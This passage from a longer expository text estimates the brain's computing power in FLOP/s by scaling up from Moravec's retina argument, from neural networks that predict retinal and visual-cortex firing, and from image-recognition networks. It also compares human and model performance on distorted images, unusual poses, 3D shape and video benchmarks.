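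Even perfect measurements would not settle which quantity is proportional to computation. Anders Sandberg, who worked on computational neuroscience, argued for neuron count in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and several of his readers. Sandberg thought that differences in tissue structure made volumes impossible to compare. He wrote that the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina by neuron count. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his scaling factor is smaller than Moravec's, so it makes the estimate for the brain 10 to 100 times lower.

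Moravec replied that evolution could just as easily build two small neurons as one neuron twice as large, since both take the same materials and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximize the computation in each unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

The cerebellum is a reason not to scale by neuron count. It has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and most of its neurons are tiny cells with comparatively few synapses. Scaling by neuron count would assign it about 80% of the brain's computation. Yet some people born without a cerebellum have only mild intellectual impairments, though others have severe ones, and their movement can also be impaired.

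But Moravec's example can also be used to argue for counting synapses, which could raise his estimate. If the retina has a billion synapses, its neurons have about ten each, while neurons in the brain average between 1,000 and 10,000. Scaling by volume already assigns 1,000 instructions per second to each neuron in the brain, compared with 10 in the retina. This hundredfold difference is the same as the one given by the low end of the range for synapses.

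### Whether the retina is typical

The retina does more than detect edges and motion, and Carlsmith lists several of its other computations. Ganglion cells can respond to where a moving object is about to be, which makes up for the delay in converting light to nerve signals. Some ganglion cells signal when an expected flash doesn't come after a regular series. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, although a neuron's pulses can represent a range of only about a hundred to one. It also helps suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another, when the image moves across the retina too fast to be useful.

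In the 1998 exchange, Moravec maintained that his method covered every relevant mechanism "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Some of these findings are such results, so his figure for the retina is probably too low. The extra computations increase the number of instructions needed for each fibre, but the number of fibres stays at a million because cells of all types share the same optic nerve. If a program needed 1,000 instructions per result instead of 100, the estimate would rise to 10^10 for the retina and 10^15 for the brain.

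At least one of the functions that Moravec left out, the retina's adjustment to light, seems to need little computation. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture it. Networks that predict the firing of ganglion cells use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, but they have to reproduce the pulses themselves. Carlsmith said he would be somewhat surprised if the omitted functions accounted for a gap that large.

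Another objection is that the retina is unusual tissue. Sandberg described it as highly optimized and stereotyped, meaning that the same small circuits repeat across it. He also pointed out that it has to be flat to work, which puts its cells farther apart, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have significantly more computing power.

Moravec agreed that the retina is "untypical" and said he would have used another structure if he had known of one with a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his estimate for the brain could be too high, because evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue, given that vision is so important to survival and the retina has to be so thin to let light through. It could also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs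 there. He later called scaling up from the retina a "risky extrapolation" that would have to do until something better came along.

Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the brain. Meister thought the retina was not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. He said it has perhaps a hundred cell types and probably uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

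The cortex also learns much more than the retina does. E.J. Chichilnisky, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain is probably a lot more plastic, though he expected the difference to be one of degree. How much computation learning adds depends on how the brain learns, which nobody knows. In gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, a learning step takes about as much computation as running the network forward, so a network that learns all the time needs roughly twice as much computation as one that doesn't learn. Several experts Carlsmith consulted favored a figure in that range for the brain. If they are right, learning affects the estimate much less than the choice between scaling by neurons and scaling by synapses.

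Moravec expected robots to avoid most of the computing needed for learning. In the 1998 chapter, he proposed that large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning and then copy the results into every machine. That would work for skills that can be taught in advance. But people also learn new jobs and find their way around new towns, and a computer that matched the brain at those tasks would have to do some of the learning itself.

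Neurons in the cortex also have more connections than those in the retina, and more of their signals loop back to earlier stages. Stephen Baccus, another of Carlsmith's experts, said that one can largely treat signals in the retina as flowing one way. More connections per cell would make neuron count a poor basis for scaling, but they don't clearly imply more computation per synapse.

### Checks from robots, chess and memory

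Robot vision gave Moravec some evidence about tasks harder than edge detection. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) lists what programs could do in real time at different speeds. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of the space around a robot, and 10,000 MIPS for finding solid objects in clutter. He extrapolated the last figure from programs that took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer and would take about four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. He had no data beyond that speed, which is one ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

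Moravec used chess to check the top of the scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its special-purpose chips evaluated moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS would have, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a human brain. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) thought it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue had about the same computing power available for the game, which is consistent with their results.

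This is weak support, because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. The match implies an efficiency of about a third if the brain's computing power is 10^13 instructions per second, as Moravec wrote in 1988, or one three-hundredth if it is 10^15. Either number is plausible, because the brain didn't evolve to play chess. The comparison also assumes that a player's strength depends on total computation, even though Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and Kasparov did not.

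Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. He had noted that computers tend to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. At that ratio, the brain would need 100 million MIPS, the same figure he got from the retina. However, he explained that computers have this ratio because their buyers want machines that respond on a human time scale. He also gave exceptions, such as video processors, which need a lot of speed and little memory, and time-lapse security cameras, which need the reverse. The ratio reflects what people use computers for, so it can't show how fast a brain with a given amount of memory works.

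### Efficient programs for groups of neurons

Some critics thought Moravec's figure was far too low because single neurons are so complicated. In the 1998 exchange, Paul Hughes argued that microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape, might take part in computation. If they did, he wrote, the estimate would have to rise by a factor of at least a hundred. The physicist Włodzisław Duch replied that there was no evidence for this. Moravec's answer didn't depend on who was right, because he had started from what the whole retina achieves rather than from neurons. That result already includes any contribution microtubules make, and a program that produces the same result needn't imitate them.

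Moravec's functional method, which scales up from the retina, is reliable only where the retina and the rest of the brain work alike. Carlsmith notes that much of the evidence for complex computation inside single neurons comes from the pyramidal cells of the cortex, particularly from a long branch that collects signals far from the cell body. The retina's cells also compute within their branches, but perhaps not in the same way. If a cubic millimeter of cortex does more computation in such branches than a cubic millimeter of retina, Moravec's method would not account for the difference.

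The method also assumes that efficient programs exist for the rest of the brain. In the Edge essay, Moravec said his estimate allows a few hundred thousand calculations per second for the work of a few hundred neurons. Programmers could meet that limit for the retina because they knew roughly what it does and had spent years making edge detection fast. No one could write the equivalent program for a few hundred neurons involved in planning or language, because no one knew what those neurons compute. Moravec thought efficient programs were probably possible there too, since almost all nervous systems contain groups of about a thousand neurons that work together. If no efficient program can do the work of some of those groups, a computer would have to simulate them cell by cell, and 10^14 instructions per second might not be enough.

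## Networks that predict the firing of visual neurons

Researchers can estimate how much computing it takes to match a piece of neural tissue without working out what the tissue computes. They show images to living tissue, record the pulses of its cells, and train a neural network to predict those pulses from the same images. The network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the recordings. If the network also predicts responses to images it wasn't trained on, researchers can count its operations and treat the total as enough computing to do what the tissue does.

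For the human retina, this approach gives about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS. Scaling it up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

### Recording from a salamander's retina

The lower of the two retina figures comes from a network built by the neuroscientist Stephen Baccus and his collaborators at Stanford University and described in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used an array of 60 electrodes to record ganglion cells from the retinas of larval tiger salamanders while a screen showed photographs as a grid of 50 by 50 gray squares. The picture jittered to imitate the small movements of an eye at rest, and jumped once a second to imitate a shift in gaze. The researchers fitted each network to about an hour of recording and tested it on a different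 one-minute sequence, which they played five to ten times. Most of their results are averages over 26 cells from three recordings.

The network has three layers. The first applies eight kinds of filter, each covering 15 by 15 squares of the picture and the previous 400 milliseconds. The second applies eight more kinds of filter to those results, each covering 11 by 11 positions. The third computes a separate weighted sum of all the second layer's results for each ganglion cell. A threshold after each of the first two layers sets negative results to zero, and a smoother threshold follows the third. The output is each cell's firing rate in each 10-millisecond interval.

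Physiologists had long used a simpler model, a single filter followed by a threshold, which is close to the center-surround detection that Moravec counted. It predicts firing well when the whole screen flickers evenly but poorly on natural scenes. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the accuracy of an earlier version of the Baccus network improved up to three layers and then leveled off. The network had about 150,000 parameters and the single-filter models about 4,000, yet the network did better with 25 minutes of training data than a single filter did with 60. So some of the extra computation helps predict responses that an edge detector can't account for.

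The usual measure of accuracy is the correlation between predicted and recorded firing, where 1 is a perfect match. A retina's responses vary even when the same sequence is repeated, so they correlate with each other at only about 0.8. Carlsmith reports a correlation of more than 0.7 for the network. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus says the network's correlation is 85 to 90% of the retina's own. Squaring that ratio suggests that the network explains roughly 72 to 81% of the repeatable variation in firing.

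The network also reproduced several effects that were not in its training images. It anticipated motion and responded to a missing flash, both of which Moravec's estimate left out. Like Mead's chip, it could not at first distinguish an object's motion from that of the whole scene. It learned to after Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained it on films of swimming fish. A network trained this way can learn only the computations that its training images trigger.

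### Twenty billion operations per second

Baccus and his colleagues counted every multiplication and addition separately, plus one operation for each threshold in the first two layers:

| Layer | Units | FLOPs per unit | FLOPs per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 × 36 × 8 = 10,368 | 40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1 = 18,001 | 187 million |
| Second | 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 | 8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1 = 1,937 | 10.5 million |
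| Third, for one ganglion cell | 1 | 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 = 10,816 | 10,816 |

The 40 in the first layer is the number of 10-millisecond steps in 400 milliseconds. The total is 197 million FLOPs per step, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 100 steps per second.

Nearly all of this computation is in the first two layers, which every ganglion cell shares. Predicting a second cell adds only 10,816 FLOPs per step, or about a million per second. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells the network predicts. It is 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s with ten cells, a typical number for one experiment. Baccus could imagine predicting 2,500 cells, one for each square of the picture. The total would then be 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Carlsmith used 10^7 but wrote that he had no clear idea how to choose the number of cells. Using ten cells instead would have made his estimate 200 times higher.

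His other retina figure comes from a network that Batty and colleagues trained in 2017 on recordings from primates, whose retinas are more like ours. The network is recurrent, meaning part of its output at one step becomes input at the next. It explained about 80% of the variation in firing that a model could explain. Carlsmith calculated that it needs about 10^5 FLOPs per 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how the computation would grow with more cells, so he assigned the whole amount to one cell.

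Carlsmith then multiplied the result by the million ganglion cells in an eye and by a scaling factor for the brain. He used the same scaling factors as for Moravec's figure, from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

| FLOP/s | Baccus network | Batty network |
|---|---|---|
| One ganglion cell | 10^7 | 10^8 |
| One retina (× 10^6 cells) | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Whole brain, lowest scaling factor (× 10^3) | 10^16 | 10^17 |
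| Whole brain, highest scaling factor (× 10^6) | 10^19 | 10^20 |

### Why this is so far above a count for edge detection

Moravec allowed 100 instructions per ganglion cell, ten times a second. The Baccus network with 2,500 cells uses about 90,000 FLOPs per cell, a hundred times a second. The network therefore updates ten times as often and does about 900 times as much arithmetic per cell in each update.

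Some of that arithmetic is unnecessary. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained chains of seven 3 by 3 filters, then merged each chain into one 15 by 15 filter. Baccus's count is for the merged filters. Running the small filters one after another would produce the same output, apart from rounding, with about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s instead of 2 × 10^10. For 2,500 cells, the computation required would fall from about 9 million FLOP/s per cell to 2.3 million. Splitting an edge filter into one-dimensional passes saves computation for the same reason.

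The program also repeats some work across time steps. The screen showed 30 pictures a second, so the 40 steps in the first layer's window contain only about 12 different pictures, and the program multiplies each about three times. It could instead add up the weights for identical pictures beforehand and multiply each picture once. A real scene changes continuously and wouldn't allow this saving, but the repetition shows that the researchers weren't trying to minimize operations. They picked filter sizes by how well the network predicted firing.

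Cells also share work, which an estimate ignores if it assigns a whole network's arithmetic to one cell. If the Batty network could serve ten cells with little extra arithmetic, the estimate based on it would fall almost tenfold. The retina's anatomy suggests that a lot of sharing is possible. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) describes about 12 types of bipolar cell that supply about 40 types of ganglion cell. Each bipolar cell filters the image in space and time, and each ganglion cell adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells after they pass through a threshold. The filters are roughly the same everywhere on the retina, so a program could run each bipolar filter once over the image and use the results for every type of ganglion cell.

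Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a model of the whole retina might need about one simple unit (a filter and a threshold) per cell, and possibly fewer. He didn't turn this into an operation count. Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, made a similar estimate, assuming at least one multiplication for each of the retina's billion or so synapses, 12 times a second. That comes to about 10^10 FLOP/s. At the 100 steps per second that Baccus's network uses, it would be about 10^11 FLOP/s, still a hundredth of the estimate based on that network. The synapse count would have to be a hundred times too low to explain the difference.

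### Detail that sight may not need

The networks also have to reproduce each cell's firing, whether or not sight depends on it. E.J. Chichilnisky told Carlsmith that it is hard to know when to stop refining such a model, because nobody knows which of its errors matter.

An error that barely changes the correlation could matter a great deal. Baccus gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The tiger might account for a tiny part of the retina's response, so the model would still score well. A network's correlation, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether the network is good enough for seeing.

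A direct test of a model would be to send its pulses into a blind person's optic nerve and find out what the person can see. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister explains why implants can't yet do this. An electrode on the retina stimulates many fibres at once, and surgeons don't know in advance which types of cell it will reach. People with the implants he described could not tell letters apart unless a letter filled their whole visual field. He blames the connection to the fibres, and he thinks most people in the field agree that they could compute pulses good enough for sight if they could deliver them to the right fibres.

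### What the retina networks leave out

The estimates could also be too low. The Baccus network handles small gray pictures in steady light. As of 2020, Baccus's laboratory had barely tested it in dim light or with sudden changes in brightness, and had not checked whether it reproduces the way neighboring cells fire together, which most researchers think carries information. The network's memory of 400 milliseconds is too short to capture slower adaptation. It also leaves out color, although *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes ganglion cells in mice that respond to color.

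The network's input image is also coarse. The human retina has about five cones, the receptors used in bright light, for every ganglion cell, while the Baccus network with 2,500 cells would have one input per cell. More inputs would increase the computation in the first layer, which already accounts for most of the total.

Researchers disagree about how much of the retina's function remains unknown. Meister thinks the study of the retina is remarkably complete. He recalls three reviewers of a paper on a newly discovered effect who independently wrote that the existing model already explained it. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, argue that understanding is still limited for natural scenes, where moving images seem to require networks of at least three layers. They also argue that a network can predict responses well even when the explanation drawn from it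 is wrong. For example, one network that predicted the response to a missing flash suggested that several types of bipolar cell combine to produce it, but later work found that the key component was an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

This disagreement has little effect on the operation count. Meister, like Virgili and Marre, describes the retina with a few stages of filters and thresholds, and an extra stage need not add many operations. The second layer of the Baccus network accounts for only 5% of its operations. The mistaken explanation of the missing flash matters more for interpreting the estimates, because it shows that a network can match the retina's output by computing it differently. The network's operation count is therefore weak evidence of how much computation the retina does.

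Carlsmith treated the range of 10^16 to 10^20 as weak evidence that the brain needs more computing power than other methods indicate. He relied on two networks whose sizes reflected their designers' choices, and he did not know what either would look like at the scale of a whole retina. The waste in the Baccus network supports his caution, since running its filters unmerged lowers the bottom of his range from 10^16 to about 2 × 10^15 without changing the network's predictions.

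### Smaller networks

Some newer networks have fewer parameters. In *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) tested two kinds of network based on differential equations, which describe continuous change over time, against their own copy of the Baccus network. They used the Baccus laboratory's salamander data, with recordings of 9, 14 and 27 cells. The new networks had 47,000 to 60,000 parameters, and the copy had 227,000 to 422,000.

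The smaller networks made smaller average errors in the firing rate than the copy, but they were worse at timing the peaks. Their correlations were between 0.47 and 0.57, while the copy reached 0.57 to 0.59. The copy fell short of the 0.7 that Carlsmith quotes for the original, so it may not be the best version to compare against.

A network with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily perform fewer operations. Each weight in the first layer of the Baccus network takes part in 1,296 multiplications at every time step, because the filter slides across the whole picture, while each weight in the last layer takes part in only one. In the copy, each ganglion cell adds about 10,800 last-layer parameters, which make up roughly 70% of the total when there are 27 cells. Removing them would make the network much smaller but hardly any faster. Dobek and colleagues report good running times but no operation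 count, so their results don't establish that the same accuracy now takes fewer operations.

Older research gives better evidence that small models can do well, at least with artificial images. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) predicted responses to random flickering patterns using two-stage models with only thousands of parameters. These models did 53% better than a single filter. In the 2023 study, a cut-down network with three parallel pathways and two layers reproduced the main features of the response to a missing flash.

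### Predicting the visual cortex

The same method is much less successful in the cortex. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from monkeys. According to Carlsmith, the network explained 49.8% of the explainable variation in the neurons' firing, meaning the part that recurs when the monkey sees the same image again. A network first trained to recognize objects did slightly better, at 51.6%, and both beat earlier models.

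Those percentages leave out most of the variation in the neurons' firing. The researchers recorded 307 neurons and dropped almost half because the image accounted for less than 15% of the variation. In the 166 they kept, it accounted for about 28% on average, so a network that explains half of that predicts about a seventh of the total. Some of the rest is noise, but some probably reflects other brain activity. In mice, for example, the animal's movements predict activity in V1.

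Shared computation also complicates estimates for the cortex. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* reports good predictions for 2,455 neurons in mouse V1, but with a separate network for each neuron. Multiplying the operations in one such network by the number of neurons in V1 would count the same early filtering hundreds of millions of times. More recent work, such as *AVM* (2025), tries to model responses across different images and individuals. A network shared across many neurons and animals would be a better basis for estimating V1's computation, but it would also have to predict much more of V1's activity.

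## Comparing image-recognition networks with the visual cortex

A network that names the objects in photographs does a job that people's visual systems also do, and its operations are easy to count. If it does the job as well as a person, an author can scale its operation count up to the whole brain by deciding how much of the brain the network replaces:

brain FLOP/s = FLOPs per image × images per second ÷ share of the brain whose work the network does

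The share of the visual cortex's work that a network does is the hardest term to justify, though there is some reason to think the two do related things. Some units in the early layers of image classifiers respond to edges at a particular angle, as many V1 neurons do. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which a network trained only to sort images into categories predicted about half of the explainable variation in firing in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. In another experiment, researchers used a network to design images that made neurons in V4, an intermediate area, fire faster than their natural rates. Neither experiment measured the share.

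### Two estimates from two networks

Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, a network built to use little computation. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses include the right label about 95% of the time. He compares this with a human score of 94.9%, which comes from a single annotator who labeled 1,500 images. The network uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image. Won Mok Shim, a neuroscientist he consulted, said that people can recognize about ten images per second. At that rate, the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s.

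He then allowed for the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to this kind of task, and for the extra computation a network would need to recognize images as reliably as people do. For the extra computation, he considered a factor of 10 because the eye sends about a million signals to the brain, while a typical classifier takes in 150,000 numbers. A factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation used by BiT-L, a larger network that handles unfamiliar photographs better. The factor of 1,000 includes a further factor of 10 that he says he pulled "out of thin air".

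| | Share of visual capacity used | Share of the brain | Allowance for reliability | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, allowing for reliability raises the network's 10^10 FLOP/s to 10^12. Dividing by the share of the brain that the network replaces then gives an estimate for the whole brain, which is 10^15 if the share is 0.1% and 10^16 if it is 0.01%. Each row gives a range because Carlsmith estimated that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 billion neurons and V1 has 0.3 to 3 billion. Every row uses the same network, so the entire 30,000-fold spread comes from his assumptions about people and the cortex.

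Carlsmith had one rough way to check the share of V1's work that a network does. In the monkey recordings by Cadena and colleagues, networks predicted about a seventh of the variation in firing for roughly half of the V1 neurons, which comes to 7% overall if they predicted nothing for the rest. If the network does 7% of V1's work and the allowance for reliability is 100, matching the whole brain takes between 5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But Carlsmith doubted that the share was even well defined, and compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The share of firing that a network can predict may also differ from the share of V1's capacity that a task uses.

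A forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, makes a simpler calculation with a much larger network. CoAtNet-7 has about 2.5 billion parameters and uses 2.6 × 10^12 FLOPs per image. The post assumes that it does all the work of V1, with 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons:

2.6 × 10^12 × 10 × (86 billion ÷ 280 million) = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

This estimate falls inside Carlsmith's middle range, but only by coincidence. His network needs 2,600 times less computation, but he offset that by allowing a factor of 100 for reliability and matching the network to a much smaller share of the cortex. The post makes neither adjustment. It also estimates that V1 takes up about 1% of the brain's volume, and scaling by volume instead of neurons would reduce the result to 2.6 × 10^15.

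The post's author raises several objections to the calculation. The weakest is that the eye has 120 million rods, while CoAtNet-7 takes in a 512 by 512 image. The difference matters less because each pixel has three color values, giving about 790,000 numbers, and the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. The stronger objections are that the visual system also combines the glimpses from successive eye movements into a stable scene, works out its layout in three dimensions, and keeps track of objects as they move or disappear behind others. CoAtNet-7 does none of this, and the author concludes that the assumption that an algorithm covers the whole job of a brain region "doesn't hold up".

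### Changing the network or the piece of cortex

The two choices can be separated by leaving out all allowances and assuming that each network does the whole job of the tissue it replaces. With ten images per second and five billion neurons for the whole visual cortex, the estimates for the brain are:

| Network | Replaces V1 (280 million neurons) | Replaces all visual cortex (5 billion neurons) |
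|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s |
| CoAtNet-7 | 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s |

The highest estimate is more than 40,000 times the lowest. Switching networks changes the estimate 2,600-fold, and switching from V1 to the whole visual cortex changes it about 18-fold.

Neither V1 nor the whole visual cortex is a good match for the networks. V1 mostly responds to simple local features, and later areas have to do much more before a person can name an object. Assigning object recognition to V1 alone therefore makes the estimate too high, which is why both authors treat V1 as the cautious choice. The whole visual cortex includes the areas that recognize objects, but it also does much that an image classifier doesn't. Even V1 has other functions. In mice running through a virtual maze, it responds differently to identical scenes depending on where the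 animal seems to think it is.

The choice of network depends on what counts as human performance. EfficientNet-B2 matches the annotator's score on ImageNet. CoAtNet-7's first guess is right about 91% of the time, compared with 80% for EfficientNet-B2, but some of that improvement comes from distinctions few people can make, such as between similar dog breeds. However, larger networks also tend to do better on photographs unlike those they were trained on, and people handle such photographs well.

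### How the cost per image has changed

Engineers have repeatedly found ways to get the same accuracy with less computation. The table pairs earlier networks with later ones that do about as well or slightly better on ImageNet, and gives the designers' operation counts. The designers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so their figures would roughly double under the definition of a FLOP used elsewhere.

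| Correct on first guess | Earlier network | Operations per image | Later network | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 57% | AlexNet, 2012 | 0.7 billion | ShuffleNet (small version), 2017 | 0.04 billion |
| about 71% | VGG-16, 2014 | 15 billion | MobileNet, 2017 | 0.6 billion |
| 78% to 80% | ResNet-152, 2015 | 11 billion | EfficientNet-B2, 2019 | 1 billion |
| about 80% | EfficientNet-B2, 2019 | 1 billion | AlphaNet, 2021 | 0.5 billion |

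In the first three rows, the computation required fell by a factor of 11 to 27 over three to five years. It then fell more slowly. In 2024 a medium-sized version of Google's MobileNetV4 still used about a billion operations to reach 80% accuracy, because its designers wanted it to run fast on phones. That speed also depends on how fast the chip can move data.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress on ImageNet as more computing had. They studied the computation needed to train networks, but the table shows a similar effect on the computation needed to run them. An estimate of the brain's computation based on ResNet-152 in 2015 would have been about ten times as high as one based on EfficientNet-B2 in 2019.

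Networks need more computation when they have to do more than name one object. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels all the objects in a picture, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Multimodal models, which can answer written questions about images, use far more. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest model that *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tested on matching materials, has 27 billion parameters. Such a model performs about two FLOPs per parameter for each piece of its input, so an image split into 1,000 pieces takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOPs, 20 times as many as CoAtNet-7 uses. Putting this figure into the forum calculation would give about 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. But Qwen3.8-27B also reads and writes, so some of its computation goes to tasks that V1 doesn't perform.

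### Distorted pictures and unusual viewpoints

Both estimates assume that the network recognizes objects as well as people do. A good ImageNet score doesn't establish that, because the test images resemble the training images. Carlsmith cites ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove familiar cues. Networks did 40 to 45% worse on it than on other tests, which was one reason he made an allowance for reliability.

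By 2025 the best networks had caught up with people on many distorted images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions meant to be new to the networks, because the web pictures used in training already include plenty of blur and noise. They applied each distortion, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers, at five strengths. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories, for a total of 11,400 trials.

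The best model far outperformed the best person on three distortions: stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. They were about equal on the other three, although people beat every model when the researchers broke the image into strongly bent vertical lines. This comparison picks the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each condition. It shows that networks can do each of these tasks, but estimating the brain's computation requires knowing how much computation one network uses to do them all.

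Li and colleagues also checked whether people and models made mistakes on the same images. Their measure corrects for agreement by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two observers are each right on 90% of images and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images. If this happens on 91% of images instead, halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier work with older models. The newer networks were more accurate, but their mistakes were no more similar to people's.

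Unusual viewpoints were harder for networks. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made 147 images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated into odd positions. People and models chose between two names for each image. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%, although four of the five made no mistakes on upright objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal model, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects.

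The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because an EfficientNet had misclassified them, which made the test somewhat unfair to networks. On the other rotated images, the best vision network reached 82% while people were still nearly perfect, so this selection accounts for only part of the gap.

The experiment also bears on the assumption of ten images per second. When people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to near that of the vision networks. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, including the time to read the names and press a key. A network that processes each image once may therefore match what people see at a glance but not what they see when they look longer. At ten images per second, a network could process 20 images in two seconds, so a network compared with a person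 who has unlimited time can use up to 20 times as many FLOPs on each difficult image at the same FLOP/s.

Naming the type of distortion in an image is difficult for both people and models. In *DistortBench* (2026), the best of 18 models was right 61.9% of the time. Individual people averaged 60.2%, and a majority vote among them reached 65.7%. The vote covered only 233 images, so the difference between it and the best model is uncertain.

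### Depth and solid shape

Networks have also caught up with people on some judgments about three dimensions. In *The 3D-PC* (2024), 33 people and more than 300 networks judged which objects in a scene were nearer, and nearly all of the networks came close to human accuracy or exceeded it. The study also tested whether people and networks could work out what someone at another position in the scene would see. People were almost perfect, while most networks were near chance. Extra training on the task brought networks close to human accuracy, but they dropped back to chance on a version that blocked visual shortcuts, so they had learned to pass the original test without learning the general skill.

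*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports a stronger result for networks. In about 25,000 trials, more than 300 people saw pictures of one object from two viewpoints, along with a picture of a different object, and picked the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, people averaged 78.9 and a network called VGGT averaged 83.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. VGGT was not trained on this task. It had learned to predict depth and camera position from several photographs of the same scene, and the researchers inferred its answers from its confidence in its depth predictions for each pair of pictures.

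VGGT has about a billion parameters and divides a square image into 37 by 37 patches. At two FLOPs per parameter for each patch, it uses roughly 3 × 10^12 FLOPs per image, close to the figure for CoAtNet-7. In each trial, the network processes all three possible pairs of images, or six images in total, so about 2 × 10^13 FLOPs is enough to match people on one of these trials. This estimate doesn't include naming the object or the rest of what people see in three dimensions.

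### Video and everyday visual questions

On video, people were far ahead of the best models in tests from the first half of 2026. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 800 videos with four related questions about each. Human experts scored 90.7, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4. The gap in ordinary accuracy is probably smaller, because the scoring is strict. On some sets of questions, the score is the square of the fraction answered correctly, so three right answers out of four earn 56% of the credit. On others, which build up to a conclusion step by step, answers after the first mistake don't count.

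Other video tests also found large gaps:

| Test | What it asks about | People | Best or leading model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VideoZeroBench* (2026) | small details in long videos | 67.6% | Gemini 3 Pro, 22.0% |
| *HumanMoveVQA* (2026) | how people move | 78.7 | Gemini 3 Flash, 16.3 |

The comparison in *VideoZeroBench* covers only 50 questions. The scores in *HumanMoveVQA* are adjusted so that guessing earns zero, and people answered only a subset of the questions, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. People also make mistakes. They answered 84.3% of questions correctly in *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about very brief events.

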